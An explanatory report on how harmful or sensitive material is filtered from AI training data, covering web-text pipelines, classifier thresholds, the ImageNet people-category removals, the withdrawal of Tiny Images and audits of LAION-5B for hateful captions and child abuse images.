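# Filtering harmful or sensitive content from pretraining data

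## What does it mean to filter harmful content out of training data?

Filtering training data means searching the material an AI model will learn from and removing or changing parts of it before training starts. Most filtering removes spam, broken pages and repeated text, which waste computing time. But the web also contains harmful or sensitive material, such as racist abuse, private addresses, images of child abuse and instructions that could help someone build a weapon, and a model trained on unfiltered web data learns from these too.

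Harmful content is filtered out of the text used for pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, describes pretraining as the first stage of building a model and often the one that uses the most data and computing power. In this stage, a language model works through a collection of text called a corpus. At each point it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the right token becomes slightly more likely next time. A corpus usually contains between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). People could not read that much text, so programs do the filtering.

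Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has scanned the public web since 2008 and publishes each scan as an open archive (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026). Together, the scans contain over 300 billion pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in a single scan, collected within two weeks.

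A model's training data shapes what it can later do, and a small amount of text can be enough to teach it a skill. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from English training documents, some of which contained a French phrase or two.

Image generation offers a more controlled test. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator several times on about eight million pictures, changing only the share of unsafe ones (violence, sexual material, hate imagery and the like). Each model then produced 10,000 pictures, nine in ten of them from prompts meant to provoke unsafe output. Unsafe pictures made up 16.6 percent of the output when the training set contained none, 20.6 percent when it contained 1.2 percent, and 26.4 percent when it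 contained 9.6 percent. On harmless prompts, every model's unsafe output stayed near 1 percent. The share of unsafe training pictures mattered more than their number, since the same 96,000 led to more unsafe output in a set of one million than in a set of eight million. Filtering therefore reduced unsafe output but did not eliminate it. Even when the team discarded every picture that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, 13.6 percent of the output was still unsafe. They suspect that the model can combine harmless parts into an unsafe picture.

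### One web page on its way into a model

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection turns raw web pages into training data for its language model, Beam. Suppose one of those pages is a thread on an English-language health forum. A patient describes her recovery from breast surgery and, at the end, gives her home address so that another patient can write to her.

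The thread starts as one of 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers. A parser removes the page's code and keeps the text. Another program computes a fingerprint of the text, a short string that is the same for identical texts, and uses it to find duplicates and delete all but one copy. That leaves 97 billion documents. Removing duplicates saves computing time, and Reflection also considers it a safety measure because it lowers the risk that the model memorises a passage.

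The pipeline then attaches dozens of measurements to each document. Most concern language and quality, such as length or the share of words in capitals. Two concern harm. One counts the words and phrases on the page that appear in a list of blocked terms, and the other records the category, if any, that a blocklist of websites assigns to the page's domain. The thread's surgical vocabulary might raise its count of blocked terms slightly, but the pipeline doesn't delete any documents at this step.

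Next, classifiers, which are models that score how well each item fits a category, sort the documents into mathematics, code, science and engineering, and the rest. Reflection splits the rest into English and other languages. Sorting comes first because widely used quality rules, at their usual settings, would have discarded 80 to 88 percent of the text in the technical collections that Reflection wanted to keep.

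The forum thread goes into the English pile, which holds 100.8 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates, such as the same post under a different page header, cuts the pile to 47.0 trillion. Simple rules then cut it to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cuts it to 6.7 trillion, or about one in fifteen of the original tokens. All of these steps filter for quality, but quality and harm are not completely separate. When Reflection tested its quality classifier, it included well-written pages on taboo subjects as a case the classifier might get wrong.

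Two further filters do target harm, one by removing sexual content and the other by scrubbing sensitive personal data. If both work, the thread stays in the data without the address, but if the first mistakes a description of surgery for pornography, it removes the whole thread. Reflection does not say where in the sequence these filters ran or how much they removed, and it leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Limited harm filtering like Beam's is common. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that most pretraining relies on simple filters, such as lists of web addresses and swear words, which remove only a small amount of harmful content.

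If the thread passes the filters, its quality score determines how often it appears in training. Reflection divided the English pages into twenty quality tiers, kept the top nine, and repeated the best of them about twice. A program then packs the text into sequences of 16,384 tokens and fixes their order before training begins.

Developers can also intervene after pretraining. In post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers, they teach it to refuse harmful requests. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. A company can also run a separate program that checks a finished model's output and blocks some of it. Both methods leave the knowledge inside the model, and Rathi and Radford point out that a clever prompt or a little further training (fine-tuning) can often bring it back out.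 Beam is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without an output check. Filtering avoids these weaknesses because it acts before the model has learned anything. However, developers discover filtering mistakes late, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that experiments with pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow.

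### Four kinds of target

"Harmful" covers things that have little in common, and a method that finds one of them may be useless for another.

Illegal material mainly means images of child sexual abuse. Developers can detect these with hash matching, which compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Beam's pipeline finds identical pages on the same principle. Hash matching requires no judgment about context, but it finds only files that are already on the list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests that competing developers share filters for such material, since none of them gains from having it in a corpus.

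Word lists and classifiers are the usual tools for filtering out offensive or demeaning material. The main difficulty is context, since the same slur can appear in a threat or in a court report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the reasons why filtering at scale is hard, along with the many languages of the web and cultural bias in decisions about what to remove.

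Dual-use knowledge is information with legitimate uses that could also help someone do serious harm. Text containing it usually has an inoffensive tone. A virology paper, for example, contains no slurs and would pass most tests of quality, yet a model trained on such papers may give better help with dangerous biology. A filter for dual-use knowledge therefore has to recognise the subject of a text rather than its tone or attitude, as a filter for abuse does. Whatever it removes is also unavailable to students and doctors who use the model.

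Private material, such as addresses and phone numbers, often has a recognisable format, so a program can blank it out and keep the rest of the page. Filtering private material is a separate field with its own law, and this report discusses it only where it overlaps with filtering for one of the other targets.

### What to do with a flagged item, and how large an item is

The obvious way to filter harmful content is to delete it. A developer can also reweight, which means making an item count for more or less in training without removing it. Beam repeats its best pages, which is reweighting for quality, and the same method works for harmful content. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how texts about AI affect the models trained on them, suggests combining methods: adding more text in which AI systems behave well, adding context to text in which they behave badly, and deleting selectively.

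Labelling keeps an item in the training data but marks it as harmful. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and inserted a special marker at random points in the harmful ones, with a 5 percent chance at each token. The model learns to predict the marker in harmful text. When it later writes an answer, a search procedure can drop any draft in which the model gives the marker a high probability of coming next.

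The same project also tried using an existing language model, Llama 3.1, to rewrite harmful pages as text that explains the harm. The worst pages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request. A web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, for example, became a conversation between a parent and a child about a picture of people hanging from trees. Maini and colleagues want rewriting to preserve the facts, but the excerpt they print leaves out the town and the year, and it adds trees that the original caption doesn't mention. Rewriting keeps the subject in the training data, but it can lose or invent details.

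Each of these operations acts on a unit of data. The largest unit is the website, where one blocklist entry removes every page on a domain, harmful or not. The most common unit for text is the document, usually one page. Auditors sometimes examine single sentences. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), for example, annotators judged sentences that pretraining filters had kept or removed.

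Rathi and Radford built a filter that works on tokens, the smallest unit a filter can target. In one version, the model still sees the unwanted words as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model never sees them. They argue that a model can learn from a single phrase, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases in English text, and that a document filter has to discard a whole page to remove such a phrase.

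Filtering an image dataset normally means removing individual images. Where people have sorted the images under labels, as in ImageNet, a developer can also remove a label and every image under it.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier gives each item a score, and the developer picks a threshold and removes every item that scores above it. Suppose a hate speech classifier has scored ten pages between 0 and 1, and a careful reader would call four of them hateful.

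| Page | Score | Hateful? |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post calling for attacks on an ethnic group | 0.96 | yes |
| String of slurs against a religious group | 0.91 | yes |
| Court report that quotes a racist threat | 0.78 | no |
| Leaflet urging readers to drive out immigrants | 0.66 | yes |
| Chapter of a novel with an abusive character | 0.58 | no |
| School lesson on the history of lynching | 0.41 | no |
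| Courteous essay on the inferiority of one race | 0.33 | yes |
| Football report | 0.12 | no |
| Soup recipe | 0.03 | no |
| Bus timetable | 0.01 | no |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags five pages, of which three are hateful. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is three out of five, or 60 percent. Recall, the share of harmful items that the filter flags, is three out of four, or 75 percent. The court report and the novel are false positives, harmless items that the filter flags. The filter misses the courteous essay, which is the fourth hateful page.

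Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases precision to 100 percent, since both flagged pages are hateful, but recall falls to 50 percent. Lowering it to 0.3 catches all four hateful pages but also flags the history lesson, and precision drops to 57 percent. No threshold classifies every page correctly, because the classifier scores the court report higher than the leaflet, and fixing that would require a better classifier.

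One way to choose a threshold is by its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The score is 0.67 at the two higher thresholds and 0.73 at the lowest. Rathi and Radford used F1 to set their main filters. Maini and colleagues ran two classifiers over each page and kept the higher score to prioritize recall.

F1 treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, which they seldom are. A developer searching for images of child abuse will accept many false positives. In other cases, both errors do visible harm. The annotators in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* marked an advertisement for cannabis sweets as an invitation to drug use, though the pretraining filters had not removed it. But one annotator wanted to keep a medical sentence because removing it would deprive people with the condition of health information.

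At web scale, even a very good filter makes a lot of mistakes. Reflection tested a filter it built to catch scanned pages on which the text-recognition program had got stuck repeating itself. The filter reached 89.5 percent precision and 92.0 percent recall, and wrongly flagged only 0.06 percent of clean pages. At that false-alarm rate, a filter applied to 97 billion mostly harmless web documents would delete some 58 million of them by mistake. Recall is harder to measure because a random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Reflection had to add extra suspect pages to its test set and then correct for having added them. It gives no such figures for its filter on sexual content.

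## How did ImageNet remove and rebalance its categories of people?

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted into 21,841 categories. Developers have used it for more than a decade to train image-recognition programs. It is much smaller than a web corpus, and a few people can review its list of categories by hand. The ImageNet team reviewed the categories that describe people in this way and eventually deleted all but 158 of them.

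### Picture labels from a dictionary

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) traces the problems with these categories to how ImageNet's creators built the dataset in 2009. They wanted to illustrate the nouns of English, which they took from WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, where "coffee table", for example, falls under "table". Each set became a category in ImageNet.

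For each category, a program searched for its words on several image search engines, in several languages, and downloaded the results. Only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so the creators hired more than 50,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to go through over 160 million candidate pictures. Each worker saw a category's name and definition with a batch of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that contained an example of the category. A picture entered the dataset if enough workers agreed that it did.

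WordNet's branch for people accounts for 2,832 categories in ImageNet and about 8 percent of its pictures. The nouns in this branch include insults, diagnoses, religions and moral judgments. In 2009, ImageNet's creators dropped every category whose dictionary definition contained a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur", but offensive words without such a warning remained.

Hardly anyone discussed the people categories for the next ten years. Most research used a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual competition, and only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

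### What the critics found

*Excavating AI*, a September 2019 essay by Crawford and Paglen, reported that the full dataset labelled a child in sunglasses "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat "snob". The dataset also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, a difference that a person's face doesn't show. Crawford and Paglen trained a classifier on the people categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Some visitors who uploaded selfies were shocked by the racist and offensive labels it returned.

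In their essay, Crawford and Paglen object that some of the labels are slurs, which a developer can delete. They also object to labels such as "debtor" and "kleptomaniac", because a photograph doesn't show whether someone is either. They compare the attempt to read such things from a picture with physiognomy, the pseudoscience of judging character by the face. They argue that deleting offensive terms or evening out the demographics cannot repair a dataset built on the assumption that pictures reveal these things.

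In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined the popular 1,000-category subset. Using face-recognition models, they found people in 83,436 of its pictures. They then used a classifier for sexual content to pick out suspicious categories and checked those by hand. In five clothing categories, including "bikini" and "miniskirt", they confirmed 62 pictures that were pornographic, showed exposed private parts, or were voyeuristic shots taken on beaches or up women's skirts. They could easily identify some of the women with a reverse image search. Cleaning up the people categories could not have removed these pictures, because they were filed under clothing.

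The automated part of this audit probably missed many faces. ImageNet's own team later had people check the output of a commercial face detector and found faces in 17 percent of the subset's pictures, roughly three times as many as Prabhu and Birhane's models had flagged. The team then made a version with blurred faces. According to ImageNet (2021), this version can replace the original for testing object recognition with only a marginal loss of accuracy.

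Yang and colleagues had already begun revising the people categories when Crawford and Paglen published their critique. They started in September 2018, disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, and posted a summary of their results two days before the date on Crawford and Paglen's essay. In a statement that The Art Newspaper (2019) printed, Crawford and Paglen welcomed the planned deletions as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would settle the deeper issues.

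### First cut: offensive and sensitive names

Twelve graduate students, who came from four countries, did the first round of filtering. Their spreadsheets listed each category's name and WordNet definition, without any pictures. They rated each category 0 for offensive, 1 for sensitive or 2 for safe. Every category started at 0, so it counted as offensive until a student changed the number. The students needed the definitions because a name like "lightweight" can mean a wrestler, which is safe, or a person of no significance, which is not.

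Yang and colleagues wanted no offensive or sensitive category to be labeled safe, so they told the students to choose the lower number when in doubt. In terms of the previous section's threshold example, they wanted full recall of unsafe categories and accepted any number of false positives.

"Sensitive" covered any word that might offend if someone applied it wrongly. The team's examples included "Russian", "Asian", "Christian", "Republican", "transgender" and "woman", as well as unflattering words such as "thief" and "underling". This reasoning makes sense for a picture dataset, because a program that claims to pick out Christians from photographs could easily offend people even though "Christian" is not an insult.

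The students marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories unsafe. The paper doesn't divide these into offensive and sensitive categories, but according to the 2019 summary, 2,394 categories were either safe or sensitive, which leaves 438 that the students considered offensive in themselves. The other 1,155, nearly three quarters of the unsafe list, were sensitive, like "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist". The labels were not always consistent, since "woman" was an example of a sensitive category but "daughter", "sister" and "mother" passed as safe.

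Removing the unsafe categories deleted 600,040 pictures, just over half of those in the people branch. Twelve students in one university department judged which categories were unsafe, and they can't represent everyone a label might offend. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned a way for visitors to ImageNet's website to report more categories.

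### Second cut: words that are hard to picture

The second round dealt with categories that are inoffensive but unsuitable as labels for photographs, such as "philanthropist". ImageNet's original procedure let these in because search engines favour distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian" mostly returned people in traditional costume, and the workers agreed that the pictures matched the label. Bahamians wear such costumes only on special occasions, but a model trained on these pictures can't learn that.

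To find these categories, the team used imageability, a measure from psycholinguistics of how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated the 1,239 remaining categories from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). The team tested the workers with twenty words that have obvious answers, such as "skier" and "agnostic", and discarded all ratings from anyone whose answers were too far off. It collected ratings for each category until the latest three all fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones, which took about nine ratings per category.

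Half of the categories scored 2.60 or less. Only 158 reached the cut-off of 4, including "rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20), while "bookworm" (3.77) and "job candidate" (2.64) did not reach it. The team chose 4 after looking through the results, and other researchers can choose a different value.

| Step | Categories removed | Pictures removed | Categories left | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
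| Original people branch | – | – | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe names | 1,593 | 600,040 | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Imageability below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 | 158 | 133,697 |

Yang and colleagues point out a weakness in their measure. It records how easily a word calls up a picture, but the dataset needs words whose meaning a picture can show. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, probably because raters thought of a daughter they knew, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Unfamiliar words scored low because raters had no such example in mind. "Cotter", a word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

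The team also checked the imageability scores by training a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. The classifier named the right category for 63.8 percent of test pictures where the score was 4 or higher, and for 53.0 percent where it was lower. The correlation between score and accuracy was weak (r = 0.23). One exception was "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, which scored only 2.5 for imageability. The classifier still labelled 89 percent of its pictures correctly, because many of them wrongly showed ancient artefacts and no person.

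The team first planned to delete only the unsafe categories and to mark the hard-to-picture ones as unsuitable for training, but the version ImageNet released in 2021 leaves out both. ImageNet says it deleted 2,702 categories. This is most likely a slip, because the two cuts add up to 2,674, which matches the dataset's drop from 21,841 categories to 19,167. The picture counts also support the lower figure. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) gives totals for the old and new versions that differ by 1,043,587 pictures, exactly the sum of the two cuts.

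### Evening out who appears in the pictures

Removing categories does not change who appears in the remaining ones, so Yang and colleagues also examined the people in those pictures. They drew 100 random pictures from each of the 139 remaining categories that had at least 100. From the characteristics that US anti-discrimination law protects, they selected the three that a photograph can show: gender, skin colour and age. Workers recorded perceived gender as male, female or unsure; skin as light, medium or dark; and age in four bands.

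The team measured each worker's reliability on pictures it had already labelled. For each picture, it divided the number of labels that the worker and the team shared by the number of different labels that either had used. Suppose a picture shows a dark-skinned woman and a light-skinned girl, and a worker mistakes the girl for an adult. The worker uses four labels (dark, light, female and adult) and the team uses the same four plus child, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The team dropped workers who averaged below 0.5. It accepted a label only when at least two workers, and at least half of those who had seen the picture, agreed on it.

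Women were underrepresented overall. On average, only 6.2 percent of the pictures in a category had the dark-skin label, and the categories with many such pictures tended to match stereotypes, such as "rapper" (66.4 percent) and "basketball player" (34.5 percent). "First lady" reached 51.9 percent because most of its pictures show Michelle Obama.

The team decided not to publish the labels, although other researchers could have used them to test their models on each group separately. Some of the labels were bound to be wrong, and it can be distressing to see one's gender, skin colour or age misstated in a public dataset. The team also decided against searching for more pictures of the missing groups, because the same search engines had produced the imbalance.

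Instead, Yang and colleagues designed a web tool that would use the labels without showing them. A user picks a category, one characteristic and a target mix, and the tool deletes pictures of the overrepresented group until the rest match the target. Suppose a category has 400 pictures of men and 100 of women, and the user wants equal numbers. The tool first sets aside a tenth of the smaller group, which leaves 90 pictures of women. It then cuts the pictures of men to 90, leaving the user with 180 of the original 500.

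The tool leaves out a tenth of the pictures of women to protect privacy. If it kept all 100, anyone who compared the balanced set with the full one would know that every missing picture had the label "male". With ten women among the missing, nobody can be certain about any one picture. The protection is weak in such an unbalanced category, however, because 310 of the 320 missing pictures, or 97 percent, are still of men. Two further rules stop users from extracting the labels more directly. Users must request at least two groups, so that nobody can download only the pictures of women, and each group must contain at least ten pictures.

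The team let users choose the target mix because the right one depends on the purpose. Someone who wants an activity-recognition model to make about as many mistakes with women as with men may need equal numbers of each. Someone else may want the proportions to match the census. Some targets make no sense, such as an even spread of ages in the category "baby". The team estimated that equal shares were feasible in 131 of the 139 categories for gender, 117 for skin colour and 81 for the three adult age bands.

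Balancing by deletion discards many pictures, as the example shows. The tool therefore handles only one characteristic at a time, because balancing gender and skin colour together would leave very few pictures. Reweighting would keep them all, but publishing the weights would reveal the labels. The team concedes that withholding the labels also prevents outside researchers from using them to measure a model's error rates for different groups.

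Probably no one outside the team ever used the rebalancing tool. Yang and colleagues said in 2019 that they were building it. ImageNet's announcement of the 2021 version covers the deleted categories and the blurred faces but not the tool, and the project's page offers only the paper. ImageNet did remove categories, but the rebalancing seems to have remained a proposal.

### What the repaired version still contains

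Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 pictures in the 2021 version that had belonged to deleted categories. Many pictures in ImageNet are filed under more than one label, and deleting one label leaves the copy under the other. Some of the remaining labels are harmless, such as "singer" for a picture that was also under "songstress". Others are worse than the deleted ones, with pictures from "cover girl" remaining under "G-string" and pictures from "lover" under "bosom". The number is small next to the million pictures that were removed, but it shows a weakness of filtering by category, which is that a developer has to find every place where a picture is filed to delete it completely.

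Luccioni and Crawford also object that the team never defined "safe", which makes it hard to tell for whom the remaining pictures are safe. The category "sleeper" contains candid photographs of people asleep on trains and in bed. "Birth" contains graphic pictures of deliveries, and "model" consists almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic.

This criticism of the students' work is only partly fair. Luccioni and Crawford write as if the students had judged images, but they judged names and definitions. Yang and colleagues state that "safe" means only that a category's name is not offensive, and that it may still be impossible, useless or unethical to infer the label from a photograph. In their instructions, they also explain "sensitive" and "offensive" through examples, but they never say whose sense of offence counts. The objection does identify a real gap,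 because both cuts tested words, and a category with a harmless name can be full of harmful pictures.

The disagreement over imageability is narrower than it looks. Luccioni and Crawford complain that "stranger" and "friend" describe relationships, which no photograph can show, and ask why a woman holding a child should count as a "mother". Yang and colleagues had already reported that "mother" contains mainly women with children and "beekeeper" mainly people with bees, and wondered whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball". They conclude that users should be careful with the remaining categories, while Luccioni and Crawford conclude that dataset creators should stop assigning categories to people. Luccioni and Crawford's argument is convincing for kinship and character, which a picture doesn't show, but much weaker for a category like "skier".

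Neither removal addressed consent. Nobody asked the people in the photographs for permission, and many of them are easy to identify. Prabhu and Birhane suggest replacing such pictures with new ones of people who have agreed to take part and been paid fairly. They acknowledge that only wealthy institutions might be able to afford such a dataset, and that most of the people in it might be poor.

### Tiny Images: withdrawal instead of repair

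Like ImageNet, the dataset described in *80 million tiny images* took its labels from WordNet. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman entered 75,062 WordNet nouns directly into search engines, collected 79,302,017 pictures, and shrank each to 32 by 32 pixels. Prabhu and Birhane found racist and sexist slurs among the labels, and VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 million tiny images data set* reports nearly 2,000 pictures under a single racist slur.

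Prabhu and Birhane recommended deleting the offensive categories, as was done with ImageNet. At first the owners seemed to agree. Torralba told a reporter that they had taken the dataset offline to remove the offending material, according to The Register's *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset*. In their official statement, however, they said the dataset would not return, because there were 80 million pictures and, at 32 by 32 pixels, people often can't make out what a picture shows. Even if someone inspected all of them by hand, offensive ones might remain.

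Deleting the slurs from Tiny Images' list of nouns would have been feasible but laborious, since the list was about 26 times as long as the one the twelve students read for ImageNet. But it would have dealt only with the names. ImageNet's leftover pictures show how many problems can remain after a list is cleaned, though a person can at least look at an ImageNet picture and see what is wrong with it. The owners of Tiny Images could not promise that about their pictures, so withdrawing the dataset was the more honest choice.

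### Old versions stay in use

Repairing or withdrawing a dataset does not change the copies that people have already downloaded. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 image models in a popular public library, all pretrained on some version of the full ImageNet. Only one had used the repaired version, although 20 of the 65 were trained after its release. Another 24 had used the official 2011 version, which ImageNet no longer offers, and 38 had used Google's or Microsoft's in-house copies of the old dataset. The last two had used an unofficial version without the smaller categories. At least 62 of the 65 models were therefore trained on the categories that the team later deleted. The survey covers only open models up to 2023, and nobody knows how many commercial systems were trained on the same data.

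The old version is still easy to find. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, the *imagenet 22k wds* page offers all of its categories, with a note that a newer release has replaced it and that some of the deleted categories were offensive or sensitive. Labels can also remain in other datasets. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 unsafe categories in Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures that also took its labels from WordNet. The widely used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets are derived from Tiny Images.

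Other datasets have also stayed in use after being withdrawn. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes a study of six popular withdrawn datasets, which found that researchers kept using all of them. The guide calls them "zombie datasets". This happens partly because withdrawals are poorly communicated. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) points out that in three of the six cases the owners gave no reason for the withdrawal. There is also no standard procedure for telling users to stop. The owners of Tiny Images communicated better than most, publicly explaining the withdrawal and asking users to delete existing copies.

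Crawford and Paglen also see a danger in complete removal. Models trained on a withdrawn dataset stay in use, and once the data is gone, outsiders can no longer trace a model's mistakes to the labels it learned from. They would prefer to let researchers study such datasets without putting them back into circulation, but leave the details to future work.

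## How are collections of billions of images cleaned?

Twelve students could review ImageNet's people categories because there were only 2,832. Many newer image collections are far larger and have no categories. Instead, each picture has a caption from the web page where it appeared. Programs do nearly all of the cleaning. The best-documented example is LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned pictures that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. LAION-5B is open, so outsiders could search it for harmful material, which they can't do with most companies' collections.

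### Matching pictures with captions

To build LAION-5B, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched Common Crawl's records of web pages for images with alt-text, a short description that a screen reader can read aloud to a blind visitor. They used the alt-text as the caption, detected its language with a program, and downloaded the images with about 300 small cloud computers. They dropped every pair with a caption under five characters or an image file under 5 kilobytes.

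Many of the remaining captions had little to do with their pictures, because website owners also fill alt-text with advertising and search keywords. To find the mismatches, the team used CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two equally long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and was trained to make them similar when the caption belongs to the picture. The team measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It discarded English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. This step removed about 90 percent of the original 50 billion pairs and left just under 6 billion.

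The CLIP filter tests whether a caption fits its picture, so an insulting caption can pass if it describes the picture well. The filter also brings CLIP's biases into the collection, including those about whose pictures to keep, which a later section covers.

LAION ran two classifiers on the CLIP embeddings to find harmful pictures. One scores each picture for sexual content from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and the other detects content such as violence and degradation. LAION tried to remove illegal pictures but deliberately kept offensive ones. It published scores with them so users could decide what to leave out and researchers could study filtering.

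The classifier for sexual content flagged about 3 percent of the pictures. According to the collection's announcement, *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), it correctly classified 96.1 percent of 3,000 hand-labelled pictures. Half of those pictures were unsafe, but unsafe pictures are much rarer in the full collection, so we can't tell from this result how many of the flagged pictures are false positives.

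LAION distributes a table of links to pictures, not the pictures themselves. Each row also holds the picture's caption, dimensions, CLIP similarity and other scores. Anyone who wants to train on the pictures has to download them from the original websites, where some have since disappeared or changed.

### Hateful captions

Because the sexual-content score depends only on the picture, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) examined the captions in *Into the LAION's Den*. They compared the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion image-caption pairs, with LAION-400M, a set of 400 million English pairs that LAION had released a year earlier. They drew 100,000 captions from each of the 32 files in the smaller collection and the 128 files in the larger one, for samples of 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions.

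Birhane and colleagues scored the captions with pysentimiento, a program that detects misogyny and racism. It gives each text three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful content, targeting of a specific group, and aggression. They counted a caption as harmful if any score exceeded 0.5. By this measure, 0.298 percent of the captions in LAION-400M were harmful, compared with 0.344 percent, or about 8 million captions, in the larger collection.

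Birhane and colleagues report this as a rise of about 12 percent. They cautiously compared the top of the 95 percent confidence interval for the smaller collection (0.304) with the bottom of the interval for the larger one (0.341). Their best estimates differ by 15 percent. Both percentages are relative; the count rose from about 30 to 34 captions in every 10,000.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that hateful content grows with the size of a dataset, but two collections are not enough to show this. LAION also used a looser CLIP filter for the larger collection. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, gives a cut-off of 0.3 for the smaller collection, compared with 0.28 for English pairs in the larger one. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, and they also suspect that LAION drew on worse parts of Common Crawl the second time. Because the table lists each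 pair's similarity, someone could make a fairer comparison by dropping the pairs below 0.3 from the larger collection and counting again.

The counts also depend on how pysentimiento scores captions. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a caption complaining that government spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs. Readers would disagree about whether this is hateful or ordinary politics. Birhane and colleagues know of no research on how well the program handles different varieties of English. If it makes the same mistakes in both collections, the comparison still holds, but the absolute numbers are less certain.

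They also checked whether LAION's picture score would have caught the hateful captions, but it was only weakly correlated with how hateful the captions were (r = 0.23). About 6 percent of the pictures that LAION's classifier flagged as unsafe had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24 percent of the rest. But the classifier flags only about 3 percent of all pictures, so at these rates, deleting every flagged picture would leave more than half of the hateful captions in the collection. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive pictures. Image generators learn from captions as well as pictures, but a classifier that scores only the picture can't catch these captions, because an ordinary photograph of a woman gets the same score whatever its caption.

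Birhane and colleagues recommend scoring pictures and captions separately, publishing the raw scores, and letting users choose their own thresholds. Someone training a model to illustrate children's stories may want a stricter threshold than someone generating stock photos. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the curators of DataComp CommonPool, a newer collection of 12.8 billion pairs, filtered both the pictures and the text.

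An earlier version of the audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), also tested models trained on the two LAION collections. The models had to match portraits of people with "human being" or one of seven offensive labels. In models trained on the larger collection, the tendency to choose "human being" was half as strong. The tendency to choose "criminal" was twice as strong for Black women's faces and five times as strong for Black men's. This doesn't show that hateful captions were the cause, because the collections differ in many other ways.

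### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION had tried to keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of its collections from the start. Its filter used CLIP to compare each picture with a list of keywords. David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, criticised this approach in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Some of the keywords were legal terms, which an image model has not learned to recognise. Thiel argued that a child-protection organisation could have helped LAION remove all known CSAM while building the collection.

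Thiel's team began examining LAION-5B in September 2023, after an outsider reported problematic pictures in it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how the team compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images, searched for pictures similar to confirmed ones, and used a classifier to find abuse images that might be new. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the pictures themselves. An outside service checked the links, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

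The study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. About 30 percent of the links the team checked were already dead, so developers who had downloaded the pictures earlier may have trained on more of this material than the study could find.

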